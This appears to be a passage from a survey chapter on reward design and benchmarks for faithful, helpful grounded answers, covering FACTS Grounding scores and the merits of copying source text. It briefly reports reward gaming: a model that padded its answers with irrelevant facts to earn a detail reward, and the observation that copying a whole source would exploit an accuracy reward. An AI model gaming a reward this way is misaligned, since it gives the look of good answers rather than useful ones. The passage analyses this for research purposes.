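| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |
| All three, $\lambda=0.01$ | 67.1 | 32.8 | 51.8 |
| All three, $\lambda=0.1$ | 67.0 | 44.2 | 45.7 |

The relevance term raised the win rate by almost 11 points and lowered accuracy by only 1.6. Rewarding detail without relevance hurt helpfulness most, because the model padded its answers with true but irrelevant general facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues chose the version without a detail term as their main model. It still gave more correct claims per answer than the original, perhaps because the $+1$ in the accuracy term slightly favours longer answers. An answer with one claim scores 0.5 if that claim is correct, while an answer with 30 correct claims out of 30 scores 0.97.

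They also tried DPO, with pairs of similar length that differed in accuracy. It reached nearly the same accuracy, 67.8%, but a win rate of only 37.8%. The fairest comparison is with the accuracy-only reward, which also leaves out relevance and had a win rate of 43.5%. Both reinforcement learning and the relevance term therefore seem to have helped, with the relevance term helping more.

This experiment tested world knowledge without a supplied text, and no human checked the results. In grounded dialogue, a program could check claims against the source instead of the web. A reply that copied the whole source would then score almost perfectly for accuracy, and only the relevance judge could penalise it, because the reward has no term for rewording. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) similarly adds a reward for general quality to its factual rewards, but penalises excessive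 length, whereas Chen, Kulikov and colleagues experimented with rewarding detail.

### Benchmarks that reject unhelpful answers

Some benchmarks now build the same principle into their scoring. In Google's FACTS Grounding, a model receives a long document and a request, and language models judge its answer. According to *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025), an answer counts as accurate only if the prompt supports every claim that needs support. The benchmark also disqualifies answers that don't sufficiently address the request, even if they are fully grounded. One disqualified answer reads, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." Another ignores a user's request for the main causes of the Great Depression.

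Without this rule, short answers would have a large advantage. If each claim independently had a 99% chance of being grounded, an answer with five claims would pass 95% of the time and one with thirty claims only 74% of the time.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reports scores on a second version of the benchmark with improved judges. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash with 69.9%, GPT-5 with 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro with 69.0%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, although it did much better on the leaderboard as a whole. GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, almost 20 points below the older GPT-5.

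A single score can't show whether a model failed by adding unsupported claims or by not answering the request. The leaderboard's test with images reports the two kinds of failure separately. GPT-5 avoided contradictions in 64.7% of its answers and covered the essential facts in 59.9%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 58.8% and 67.7%. Only answers that pass both checks count as accurate, and the two models were close, at 44.1% and 46.9%. The same breakdown for grounded answers would help developers see whether a training method had reduced one kind of failure while increasing the other.

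### The case for copying

FACTS Grounding doesn't penalise copying in itself, so an answer that quotes the right passage can pass. There is a good argument that it should. A small change of wording can change the meaning of a reply about a drug dose or the terms of a contract, and a user can check a quotation against its source much more easily than a paraphrase.

There is strong evidence that copying makes text more faithful. Durmus, He and Diab (2020) found in *FEQA* that factual errors became more frequent as summary sentences became more abstractive. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues want models to reword, but they accept that a developer who cared only about faithfulness could build a more extractive system. Their most extractive model was trained on less than a quarter of the Gigaword data and was still more faithful than the model trained on all of it. In the dialogue study by Daheim and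 colleagues, the two methods with the most attributable replies on Wizard of Wikipedia were also the two that copied most. Copy-paste training, mentioned earlier, deliberately uses copying to improve faithfulness.

A model that copies must still select what to copy, and on CHARP the models trained on FaithDial often selected poorly. Copying in the wrong place can also make a reply false, as in the earlier example about George Foreman's grill. In casual conversation, copied text can be unpleasant to read. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (2023) treats inserting source snippets into generic replies as a fault that makes dialogue tedious and incoherent.

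The right amount of copying therefore depends on the use. A model could quote the sentence that contains a dose and explain in its own words how the dose applies to the user's question. Density would penalise the quotation, and FaithDial's editing rules would have forbidden it. EWR at least lets a developer adjust the amount of copying by changing $\lambda_2$ and recombining the same trained copies of the model. When Daheim and colleagues varied $\lambda_2$ on Wizard of Wikipedia, they found a range of settings in which the model hallucinated less (as measured by the critic) and copied less (as measured by density) than after ordinary training.
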